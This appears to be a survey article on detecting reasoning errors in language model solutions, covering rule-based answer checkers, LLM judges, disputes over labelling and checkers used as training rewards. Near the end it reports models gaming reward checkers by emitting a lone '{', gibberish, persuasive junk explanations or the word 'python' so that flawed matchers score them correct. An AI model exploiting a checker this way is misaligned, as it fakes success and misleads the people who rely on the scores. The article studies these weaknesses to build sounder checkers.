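# Fixed rules and calibrated judgement in detecting reasoning errors in language model outputs

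## Two ways of flagging a reasoning error

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. When given a problem, it usually writes out some working before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this working a chain of thought. They put a few worked examples, usually eight, before each question, and this more than doubled the largest GPT and PaLM models' scores on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems.

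Written working also lets people and programs check the reasoning, which matters because wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 154 ended in the correct answer, but 24 of the 154 contained a reasoning error. (A model can recall the answer, guess it, or make a second mistake that cancels the first.) The count of 24 is slightly uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. A check that compares only answers would pass all 24. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, raise the same concern about teaching, noting that solutions with wrong answers are easy to filter out, but a student may still receive a solution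 with the right answer and bad steps.

Locating an error in a solution requires dividing the solution into steps, which are judged individually and are usually numbered lines or paragraphs. Yeadon and colleagues asked for numbered steps, while Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to start each step on a new line. Most studies then look for the first error, the earliest step that is wrong under the study's labelling rule, though these rules differ between studies. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, point out that later steps inherit the mistake, so whether each is correct on its own no longer has a clear answer.

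A detector is any rule, program or model that flags steps or whole solutions as wrong. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) formally describes one that takes the steps in order and returns *i*, the position of the first faulty step, or ∞, meaning that every step is correct. The definition assumes that one can check each step using only the problem and the earlier steps.

A detector can flag a reasoning error by fixed rule or by calibrated judgement. A fixed rule, or hard criterion, is a test set in advance that a program can apply, such as recalculating a sum. It always gives the same verdict on the same input. Calibrated judgement is an estimate of how likely a step is to be wrong, and its probabilities should match how often errors occur. If a detector gives 200 steps a 30% chance of being wrong, about 60 of them should turn out wrong. The estimate normally comes from a model, which may be an LLM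 judge (a language model prompted to say whether a piece of reasoning is wrong, and often where) or a process reward model (a model trained to score each step).

In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback from people or LLM judges is inconsistent and hard to scale across subjects, so they use a logic solver instead. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, paid people to label every step of some grade-school word problems as correct or incorrect, because they knew of no reliable program that could do it. Their process reward model did better than a similar one whose labels came from a rule that matched intermediate results as strings of text.

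### The price of twelve pens

A small example shows the difficulty. A shop sells pens at $3 each and takes 10% off any order of more than 10 pens. The correct solution for the price of 12 pens has two steps. Multiplying 12 by $3 gives $36, and taking 10% off leaves $32.40.

Here are four ways for a solution to go wrong, or at least to raise a doubt:

- (a) The first step reads "12 × 3 = 38".
- (b) The solution takes the discount off only the two pens above ten, and gets $30 + $5.40 = $35.40.
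- (c) The solution reaches $32.40 but never mentions tax, so it has assumed that none is due.
- (d) The solution reaches $32.40 and then adds that buying more is always cheaper per pen.

A program can check (a) by redoing the multiplication. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent such errors by training their models to mark calculations in the text so that a calculator could fill in the result.

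Variant (b) is harder to check because all its arithmetic is correct. Given a reference answer (the answer a checker treats as correct), a program can compare $35.40 with $32.40 and reject the solution. But this comparison doesn't locate the bad step, and it can't be made without a reference answer. To find that step, somebody has to read "any order of more than 10 pens" and see that the discount covers the whole order. A program could do this too, but only after a person or a model had written the shop's rule into it.

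In (c), the answer matches and the arithmetic is correct. Whether there is an error depends on what one expects of a word problem. Most readers would accept the omission, and a sensible judge might give it a 5% chance of being an error. On a real invoice, the same omission could be serious.

Variant (d) is false. The price per pen drops only once, from $3 to $2.70 at the eleventh pen, so six pens cost the same per pen as five. Neither answer matching nor recalculation flags the error, because the final answer is right and the false sentence contains no arithmetic. A program could quickly find a counterexample if the claim were written as a formula, but a reader would first have to translate "always cheaper per pen" into one.

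Slips like (a) and misreadings like (b) were both common in early models. Wei and colleagues manually reviewed 50 wrong-answer solutions from LaMDA, a Google model. They judged 46% correct apart from a minor flaw, such as a calculator error or one missing step, and found major errors of understanding or coherence in the other 54%. Those proportions come from a 2022 model and are weak evidence about current ones.

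### A range between rule and judgement

Many detectors mix the two approaches, such as an LLM judge that works from a checklist. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a baseline judge whose prompt defines a step as incorrect if it meets any of three criteria: its content is wrong, it conflicts with earlier steps or the given information, or it builds on an earlier error. In variant (a), if the next step takes 10% off $38 and gets $34.20, that step is incorrect because it builds on an earlier error, even though the subtraction is right. The definition is fixed, but the model still has to decide whether a given step builds on the earlier one.

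*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a solution in a small formal language so that different parts can be checked in different ways. A program re-evaluates the calculations and confirms that no step relies on a later claim, while a language model audits the inferences that can't be reduced to code. Another model does the rewriting, and Zhong and colleagues worry that, given a faulty solution, it may drop a condition to make the solution look valid. They therefore first have a model extract the facts and conditions from the question alone. In the pens example, it would record "10% off the whole order" before being shown variant (b).

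*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to handle something like (c). A model translates each step into formal logic (autoformalisation), and the Z3 solver tests whether the step follows from what the solution has already established. If the step neither follows from this nor contradicts it, a model proposes the missing premise. In the pen example, "no tax is due" would then appear as a written assumption. The solver can confirm that the conclusion follows given that assumption, but not that the assumption is justified. An LLM judge assesses that instead.

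These mixed systems are recent. The first verifiers, which Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021, estimated the probability that a solution was correct and were trained only on whether final answers were right. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues assessed individual steps, with people marking the first major mistake. Among solutions with right answers, they cut the share with a faulty step from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%. They got that result with a scoring model trained only on final answers, but the best result with a step-trained model was 3.5%, and the measurements were too noisy to separate the two. Lightman and colleagues (2023) then collected 800,000 human step labels, and on a harder set of maths problems their process reward model picked out a correct solution 78.2% of the time. Prompted judges lagged behind. In January 2024, Tyen reported in *Can large language models identify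 and correct their mistakes?* that the best GPT model located simple, unambiguous mistakes with 52.9% accuracy, a figure now only of historical interest. The formal and hybrid checkers came in 2025 and 2026. They include VeriCoT, VeryTrace, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which pairs Z3 with fact-checking against outside sources, and LogicTrack, which checks each step as the model writes it and makes the model try again if the step fails.

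### Counting hits and mistakes

Comparing detectors requires a few counts. In a hypothetical example, a detector might be given 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong, and be able to check only the steps that contain a calculation.

| | Wrong steps | Correct steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Passed | 10 | 340 | 350 |
| No verdict | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

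The 20 correct steps that the detector flagged are false alarms. The 10 wrong steps it passed are misses, and in practice so are the 60 wrong steps it couldn't read, because nobody gets a warning about them. Precision is the share of flags that mark real errors, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags, here 30 of 100, or 30%. Coverage is the share of steps on which a rule can return a verdict, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. On the steps it can read, the detector catches 30 of 40 errors, or 75%, and a paper that reported only that figure would make it look much better than it is.

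The "no verdict" row needs its own policy, because treating every undecided step as wrong would produce many false alarms. Hu and colleagues give such steps partial credit because the solver may be unable to decide a step that isn't wrong.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of steps or solutions that are wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested LLM judges on recorded runs of a scripted customer-support agent, some with a planted fault. One judge, given only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. Three quarters of the test runs were faulty, so its precision was about 85%. Mohammadi calculates that the same judge's precision would be 9% if only 5% of runs were faulty.

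Recall can also be misleading, because a detector can flag a flawed solution for the wrong reason. A judge that rejects variant (b) by claiming that 12 × 3 isn't 36 has not found the error. Yeadon and colleagues therefore score the flag and the location separately. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of judges that check whether cited documents are still current, is stricter and counts a fault as caught only if the judge names the right document and the right reason.

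The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in this literature. Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues use it for a missed error, where a solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning and so passes the check. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses it the same way, and *SLMJury* (2026) also uses it for a miss, where a judge accepts an incorrect solution. Mohammadi uses it for a false alarm, which is a flag on a clean run. The meaning depends on whether "positive" means "correct" or "contains an error", and papers don't always state which.

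A flag counted as a false alarm may be correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source passages, reviewed 25 flags classed as false alarms under its own labels. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error. Two were labelling mistakes, one was unclear, and none was a genuine false alarm. The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated one particular false claim, but the judges were told to flag any factual error.

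## Deciding what counts as an error

To count a detector's hits and misses, people first have to list the steps that are wrong. Two careful readers of the same solution often mark different steps, and a change in the labelling rule can cut the number of errors by more than half. This affects both approaches, because a programmer has to decide what a fixed rule should flag, and testing a judge's probabilities requires labels to compare them with.

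### False claims and bad inferences

A step can be wrong because it states something false, or because it doesn't follow from what came before. Often it is both. Variant (b) of the pen problem, where the solution discounts only the two pens above ten, shows how the two can come apart:

1. Ten pens cost $30 and the other two cost $6.
2. Taking 10% off $6 leaves $5.40.
3. The order costs $35.40.

Steps 1 and 2 are true as written, so someone looking for the first false claim would mark step 3. Someone looking for the first bad move would probably mark step 2, which discounts the wrong amount. They could even argue for step 1, since there's no reason to split the order unless they have already misread the offer.

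In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that states something false about the question, about physics or maths in general, or about the solution's earlier steps. By that definition, the first error seems to be in step 3, although an annotator might argue that step 2 implies something false about the offer.

A bad inference can also reach a true conclusion. One of the physics questions asked how fitting a mute to a violin's bridge changes a model of the instrument, including whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The solution gave "down" because the amplitude falls. The answer was right, but the reasoning was wrong, because a fall in amplitude doesn't imply a fall in frequency. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

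In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) check each step for both truth and support. They collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to olympiad-level maths problems. A step passes only if its calculations are right, it follows from the question or from earlier correct steps, and the conditions of any theorem it uses hold. Step 2 of the pen solution would probably fail, because nothing in the offer supports discounting the $6 alone.

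Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, distinguish the step that introduces an error from the later step where it becomes visible. An early mistake can look plausible until something built on it goes wrong, so a checker that reads forwards and stops at the first suspicious step may stop too late. Their method checks each step against the steps before it, then checks whether it is a sound basis for the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method examines that stretch of the solution more closely.

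Yeadon and colleagues told annotators to mark the earlier error even when a later one determines the final answer. In their example, step 2 of a solution uses a fall height of 2*R* instead of the *R* given in the problem, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number, but step 2 is still marked as the first error. Choosing the step most responsible for the answer would have required a second judgement, which the researchers considered less reliable.

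### Errors that carry forward

Many studies record only the first error. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had annotators stop at the first wrong step so that nobody had to judge later steps that inherit the mistake. This saves work, but the labels don't show whether a solution has one mistake or six.

Anyone who labels every step also has to judge the steps that build on an earlier error. Pandit and colleagues count all of these as incorrect, a strict standard modelled on competition marking.

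Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, a study of reasoning about sound recordings. They mark a later step wrong if it makes a new mistake, treats an earlier mistake as fact or actively reinforces the faulty argument. They don't mark a locally valid step wrong merely because an earlier step was wrong.

The choice can change a detector's score without any change to the detector. Suppose variant (a) continues with the steps "12 × 3 = 38", "10% of 38 is 3.80" and "38 − 3.80 = 34.20". A program that rechecks the arithmetic flags only the first. Its recall is 100% if each step is judged only on its own arithmetic, because there is then one error, but 33% under the strict view, which counts three. Zhao and colleagues' rule also counts three errors here, because the later steps treat $38 as a fact, but under that rule a step such as "if the subtotal is $38,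 the discount is worth $3.80" might not be an error.

The strict view also raises the base rate of errors. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps (42%) in Pandit and colleagues' dataset as incorrect. That figure includes steps whose only fault is that they build on an earlier incorrect step, so it overstates how often the models made a new mistake.

### Abandoned attempts and missing reasons

Models often try an approach, find that it fails and start again. Yeadon and colleagues count a false claim made during a failed attempt as an error, but not the attempt itself. In the pen problem, a solution could try the discount on two pens, go back to the wording of the offer and drop the idea without penalty. If it stated that the order costs $35.40 before dropping the idea, that step would be an error even if the next line corrected it. One of the physics solutions contained the false claim that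 a certain matrix had rank one. This counts as the first error, even though a calculation several steps later gave the rank as *d* and the claim didn't affect the final answer, which was right.

The studies also differ on whether missing justification counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues penalise a claim only if it is false, so a solution can leave out a derivation or make a plausible claim without support. Pandit and colleagues do penalise unfounded leaps. When a solution says that a second case follows "by a similar argument", their annotators have to check that the argument applies to that case. A proof that omits a case also fails, but this is hard to record with step labels because there is no step to mark.

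Both policies suit their material, because the physics questions ask for a value, whereas an olympiad problem usually asks for a proof, which graders mark on its reasoning.

Variant (c), the solution that ignores tax, therefore contains no error under Yeadon and colleagues' rules, because assuming no tax is plausible in a word problem and the solution states nothing false. Under Pandit and colleagues' rules, an annotator would have to decide whether $32.40 follows from the question, which it does if "price" means the price before tax. The disagreement is then about what the question means, so checking the reasoning more carefully will not settle it.

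Variant (d) includes the false remark that buying more is always cheaper per pen. Yeadon and colleagues' rules make this an error because they explicitly cover irrelevant false statements, even those that don't affect the result. The remark also fails Pandit and colleagues' test, since it doesn't follow from anything. Zhao and colleagues, however, define an erroneous step as one containing an objectively incorrect claim, observation or inference that undermines the validity of the reasoning. A false aside after the answer arguably doesn't undermine the reasoning, so it could be acceptable under their definition.

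### Labelling 237 physics solutions

Rules like these look clear on paper. Yeadon and colleagues also measured how consistently people could apply them.

Their questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. They kept text-only physics questions with an exact answer that required several steps of reasoning, which left 99. They used nine of these in a pilot and dropped another 11 during labelling, some because the physics was inconsistent and others because more than one answer was defensible. One question about metal fatigue, for instance, depended on a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer was based on ten million, but one million is equally standard. The 237 solutions came from the remaining 79 questions.

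The team judged the reference answers to 16 of the 99 questions incorrect or unphysical. They kept 79 questions and corrected the answers to 14 of them. A program that checked solutions against the original answers could have rejected sound solutions to those 14 questions and passed faulty ones.

In the pilot, the lead author labelled nine solutions to serve as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 others. The table gives their pairwise agreement, which is how often two annotators gave the same label to the same solution.

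| Label | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 0.859 |
| First wrong step, within one step | 0.643 |
| First wrong step, exactly | 0.434 |

Eighteen solutions is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible. In variant (b), two people can agree completely about what went wrong and still place the error at neighbouring steps. Abandoned exploration caused the most disagreement in the annotators' discussions, and the team settled its rule for such cases during the pilot.

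In the pilot, annotators also rated coherence and labelled the type of error, and the team dropped both. Annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, so the rating hardly distinguished one solution from another. Two of the error types accounted for 74.5% of 98 judgements. High agreement figures can be misleading in general, because annotators will agree very often on a label that almost never varies.

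For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions before resources ran out. A second set of labels came from a debate between models. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every solution, GPT-5.5 argued against those labels, and Claude replied. Claude then gave a final verdict after seeing a separate set of labels from GPT-5.5. On the solutions covered by both the physicists and the debate, the two sets of labels agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both sets named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance.

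The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions have a right answer and no error, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer and an error. Very few solutions had two human annotators, so these labels depend heavily on one physicist's reading, one debate and one author's decisions. The people and models producing the labels could also see the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues accept that this may have made subtle errors easier to overlook when the answer was right, in which case the count of 24 is too low.

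In eight of the 24, the error was in an abandoned attempt or was corrected later in the solution. In seven, it was a false side remark, much like variant (d). Another seven had a slip in the algebra or arithmetic that didn't change the result; in one of these, the same wrong factor entered two parts of the calculation and cancelled out. Only two, including the violin solution, had a flaw in the argument that supported the answer. Under different rules on abandoned attempts and side remarks, 15 of the 24 would not be counted as errors.

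Uncertain labels also make detectors look worse than they are. Without the reference answer, the models that Yeadon and colleagues tested named the exact step in 26% of faulty solutions on average. The average was 38% on the 19 solutions where the physicist's choice, the outcome of the debate and the final label were all the same step. The errors in those 19 are probably also more obvious, so ambiguity may not explain the whole difference.

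### Why an earlier dataset reported near-perfect agreement

By contrast, annotators agreed almost completely when labelling BIG-Bench Mistake, a 2023 dataset by Tyen and colleagues. It contains 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, including sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, at least three annotators labelled each solution, and the dataset uses the majority label. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, so it isn't directly comparable with the pairwise figures from the physics pilot. But correcting those figures for chance would lower them and widen the gap.

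Most of this is due to the tasks, which Tyen and colleagues chose partly because mistakes would be unambiguous and annotators wouldn't need expertise. In one word-sorting solution, for example, the model had to order four words but listed only three, a mistake anyone could spot without training.

For the fifth task, matching brackets, a program did most of the labelling. It generated the expected steps and marked a mistake wherever the model's symbols differed. This fixed rule worked because the solutions varied little in wording or approach. A physics problem may have several valid derivations, and the same method would mark all but one of them wrong.

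Even in mechanical tasks, some solutions reach a wrong answer without containing a marked mistake. Of the 300 multistep arithmetic solutions, 255 ended in a wrong answer but only 238 contained a marked mistake, which leaves at least 17 wrong answers without one.

An older scheme, *ROSCOE*, defined error much more broadly. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied the outputs of GPT-3-era models and listed nine types of error: grammar, factuality, hallucination, redundancy, repetition, missing step, coherency, commonsense and arithmetic. Five expert annotators used these types to rate whole solutions and individual steps.

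Several of the nine error types are faults of writing. If a solution to the pen problem remarked that twelve pens make a dozen, the remark would count as redundant under this scheme, whereas Yeadon and colleagues explicitly allow irrelevant true statements. Variant (d) fits the hallucination type, which covers irrelevant or wrong information that is absent from the problem. Variant (c) probably isn't a missing step, because that type requires the solution to lack something needed for the correct answer. A broad scheme like this is useful for describing how a model writes, but a count of all nine types would include both clumsy sentences and false ones.

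People also agree less often on an error's type than on its position. Zhao and colleagues had two people check 200 solutions, and they agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time and on the type more than 85%. Both figures overstate how reliable the scheme is, because the 200 came from solutions that two models had already labelled identically. The team discarded contentious solutions when three human annotators all gave different labels. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves the dataset with fewer of the cases where the choice of rule matters most.

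### Right answers by shortcut

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, ask whether a solution uses the reasoning the question was meant to test, whereas the disputes so far have been about whether a step is wrong. They call a solution hacked if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces that reasoning with a shortcut such as guessing or numerical search. A solution that uses a different method from the reference solution isn't hacked if experts would accept the method.

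One chemistry question asked which salt is 81% thallium by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate and correctly confirmed that it fits, but it hadn't ruled out thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%) because it never worked out their figures. In a similar question about another metal, a solution first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to exclude the other candidates. Ren and colleagues class this second solution as clean, although both solutions test a candidate.

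The thallium check contains no false claims, though someone applying Pandit and colleagues' rules might object to the leap from "fits" to "is". But a shortcut can pass both tests. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, searched the nearby odd numbers for primes and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it skips the number theory.

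It is still a proof. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six consecutive primes with the right product must be the answer. Every step is true and justified. The objection is that the problem's author wanted something else, and a checker can't tell that from the steps alone.

Ren and colleagues tested whether an ordinary step checker could find shortcut solutions. They gave it 109 of them and 117 clean solutions, all with correct answers. It flagged 85.3% of the shortcut solutions, but it also flagged 53.0% of the clean ones for local slips. They put its precision at about 42%, but these rates imply about 60% on the 226 solutions, so their figure presumably assumes a different mix of shortcut and clean solutions. At either precision, a flag from this checker is weak evidence that a solution took a shortcut. The result doesn't show that most shortcut solutions are free of wrong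 steps, since the checker flagged most of them.

For the study, specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions and judged 35.2% to be shortcuts, but only one specialist labelled each solution. They reviewed their own work afterwards, which catches slips but doesn't show how often a second specialist would have disagreed. Ren and colleagues say the specialists marked some cases as borderline.

A panel of models, which agreed with the experts on 75.4% of those solutions, then estimated how often shortcuts occurred in a much larger set. The estimated rate rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues treat the panel's rates as lower bounds because, on the expert-labelled set, it missed 40 of 103 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. That reasoning depends on how common shortcuts are. If only one solution in five contained a shortcut, the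 same error rates would produce more false alarms than misses, and the estimate would be too high.

### Where the labelling choice ends up

The wording of a fixed rule includes a choice about what to label an error, and that choice is easy to overlook. Ren and colleagues accept a numerical answer within 5% of the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues wouldn't automatically accept 0.18 when the reference is 0.175, a difference of less than 3%, because excessive rounding may be the only reason the two agree. A program that applied the 5% rule with perfect consistency would accept $33 as the price of the twelve pens. Likewise, a program that redoes each sum doesn't count a correct sum on a wrong number as an error, whether or not its author thought about that choice.

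A judge's probability can only be calibrated to somebody's labels, so it depends on what they counted as an error, even if it looks less arbitrary than a fixed rule. Among the 154 physics solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contain an error under Yeadon and colleagues' rules. Leaving out repaired errors and side remarks would reduce that to nine (6%), and counting only flaws in the argument that supports the answer would reduce it to two (about 1%). A judge that gave every one of these solutions a 16% chance of containing an error would be right on average under the published labels, but its estimate would be twelve times too high under the narrowest definition.

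Annotators can also disagree over which step contains the error. For variant (b), a sensible judge might put 55% on step 2, 35% on step 3 and 10% on step 1, which could be close to how a group of annotators would split. Checking this requires every annotator's label. Tyen and colleagues use the majority label, and Yeadon and colleagues use the lead author's decision where the two sides differed, so a judge scored on those final labels gets no credit for dividing its probability between steps when the annotators disagreed.

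## Checking answers, calculations and procedures by fixed rule

Once people have decided what counts as an error, a program can check for some errors with little computation. It can compare the final answer with a reference answer, redo the arithmetic in the working, or test whether the solution followed a required procedure. A program can do all of this without a language model, and each check catches different faults in the pen solutions.

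### Matching the final answer

Most answer checkers first extract the answer, usually from a marked box that the prompt told the model to use. They then normalise the text by removing differences that don't affect the value, such as spaces or a dollar sign, and compare the result with the reference answer character by character.

If the texts differ, many checkers then compare the answers as mathematics. The pipeline in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the difference by computer algebra. If the difference simplifies to zero, the answers are equal. Simplification doesn't always succeed, so three language models vote on the answers that this stage rejects. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar order, comparing the texts first and then using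 Math-Verify, a checking library from Hugging Face. Skywork's developers also had to box the reference answer before parsing it, because parsing it unboxed could change the expression.

The reference answer to the pen problem is $32.40. A correct solution ending in "32.4" fails the text comparison but passes the numerical one. One ending in "3,240 cents" will probably fail both, unless the program can convert cents to dollars.

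The designer decides which differences in notation a rule ignores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares grade-school answers as numbers, so 64 and 64.00 match. For harder problems, it compares most answers as normalised text, so 0.5 doesn't match ½, which is a false alarm. The exact-match test in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) also raises a false alarm when it treats −√2 + 1 and 1 − √2 as different answers.

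*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers for such false alarms by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their value, so any rejection was a mistake. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst 53.8%. The two lowest scores came from two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, which gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Each checker was scored only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the four scores don't cover quite the same rewrites. Real solutions also contain these forms in different proportions, so the scores don't measure how often a checker fails in use.

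Most of the failures had trivial causes. For example, both settings of Math-Verify accept ½ but reject ½ followed by a full stop. In the default setting, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures.

Another checker in the audit compares answers as text, then as numbers, then as algebra. It could parse 87.3% of the rewrites, and it accepted all of those. But it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It therefore rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. If the shop sold 10,000 pens for $27,000, this checker would accept an answer of $27,001.

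### Three checkers on 8,000 answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets and collected 8,000 answers from models, some that write short working and others trained to reason at length. They used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

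The table shows the share of correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the long-reasoning models, that three popular rule-based checkers rejected. The last column shows results from a separate test on general science questions.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
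| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The checkers rarely made the opposite mistake. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct, even in science.

Huang and colleagues report a headline figure of 14% for how often rules reject correct answers, but this matches the maths average for the Verl checker, which mostly compares text. The other two checkers parse the mathematics and reject 7% to 8% of correct answers on average.

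The same rules also reject a larger share of correct answers as models get stronger. The Hugging Face checker rejected about 8% of correct answers from the two long-reasoning models, clearly more than from the weaker ones. A weak model gets the hard questions wrong, so it rarely produces a correct answer in a form that is hard to match. A stronger model solves them, and its correct answers take more varied forms. It may write *n*(*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)/24 where the reference has the symbol for choosing 4 things from *n*, or 45° where the reference has π/4. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be different now, though the explanation should still hold.

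In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used two language models to recheck 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Both models classified 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found only one mistake. The checker's precision in detecting wrong answers was therefore roughly 61%. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates in the table.

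### Letting a model match the answers

A language model can recognise many of these equivalent forms. Huang and colleagues asked a model only about the answers that the rule had rejected, which are the difficult cases. A model with 7 billion parameters, not trained specifically for answer matching, recovered 59% of the correct answers among them, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. A smaller model, general-verifier, which other researchers had trained for that task, recovered 86%, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct.

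On the Skywork-OR1 questions, adding general-verifier to the Hugging Face checker cut the share of correct answers rejected from 12.3% to 2.4%, but raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 1.2% to 2.0%. The combined checker is still better for most uses.

Dropping the rule altogether can make checking less accurate. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used without the rule rejected between 22% and 28% of correct answers. Huang and colleagues think that small models overthink simple comparisons, which the rule would have settled immediately.

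### Using the checker as a training reward

Developers also use answer checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a question and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model writes four solutions to the pen problem and two are right, but the checker rejects one of the correct ones because it ends in a full stop. The rejected solution gets a reward of 0, below the average of 0.25, so training discourages correct reasoning. If the checker rejects all four, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the question. Early in one training run, Xu and colleagues' rule-based checker found no correct solution for 50% of the questions, while their two language models found none for 35%.

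Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with different checkers. When trained with the Hugging Face rules alone, it averaged 55.0% across six maths benchmarks. When an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also rechecked the answers those rules rejected, the average rose to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer.

They then fine-tuned the small matching model on labelled examples. This made it more accurate on the fixed test set, but training with it scored only 55.6% at best. After about 450 rounds, the rewards jumped while GPT-4o's separate assessment of the same answers fell. The model being trained had started to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the matcher accepted as correct. On a second dataset, training with the fine-tuned matcher scored 55.5%, below the 58.7% from rules alone.

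Other matchers have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of junk answer, and one untrained maths model accepted 77.9% of those that contained only an explanation designed to persuade it. The two versions of xVerify, a matcher that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds, and a training run with xVerify showed no collapse. But a weakness on a fixed test doesn't guarantee trouble in training, since the untrained matcher that had improved training accepted 23.6% of the empty-symbol answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model being trained wasn't strong enough to find that trick.

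Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar view in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies published up to September 2026. They argue that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and repeat it.

If a checker's errors are random, one number roughly describes their effect on training:

J = 1 − *a* − *m*

*a* is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and *m* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. J is the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. A rule that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.86. A judge that rejects 5% of correct answers but accepts 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.75. In theory, learning slows as J falls, stops when J reaches zero and reverses when J is negative.

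The theory is incomplete. In one set of coding experiments with J fixed at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. Misses that a model can exploit do far more damage. In another experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. Gupta and Joshi warn that models outside the Qwen family may respond differently, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from that family. In one of the few comparisons between families, Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

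### False alarms from rules, misses from judges

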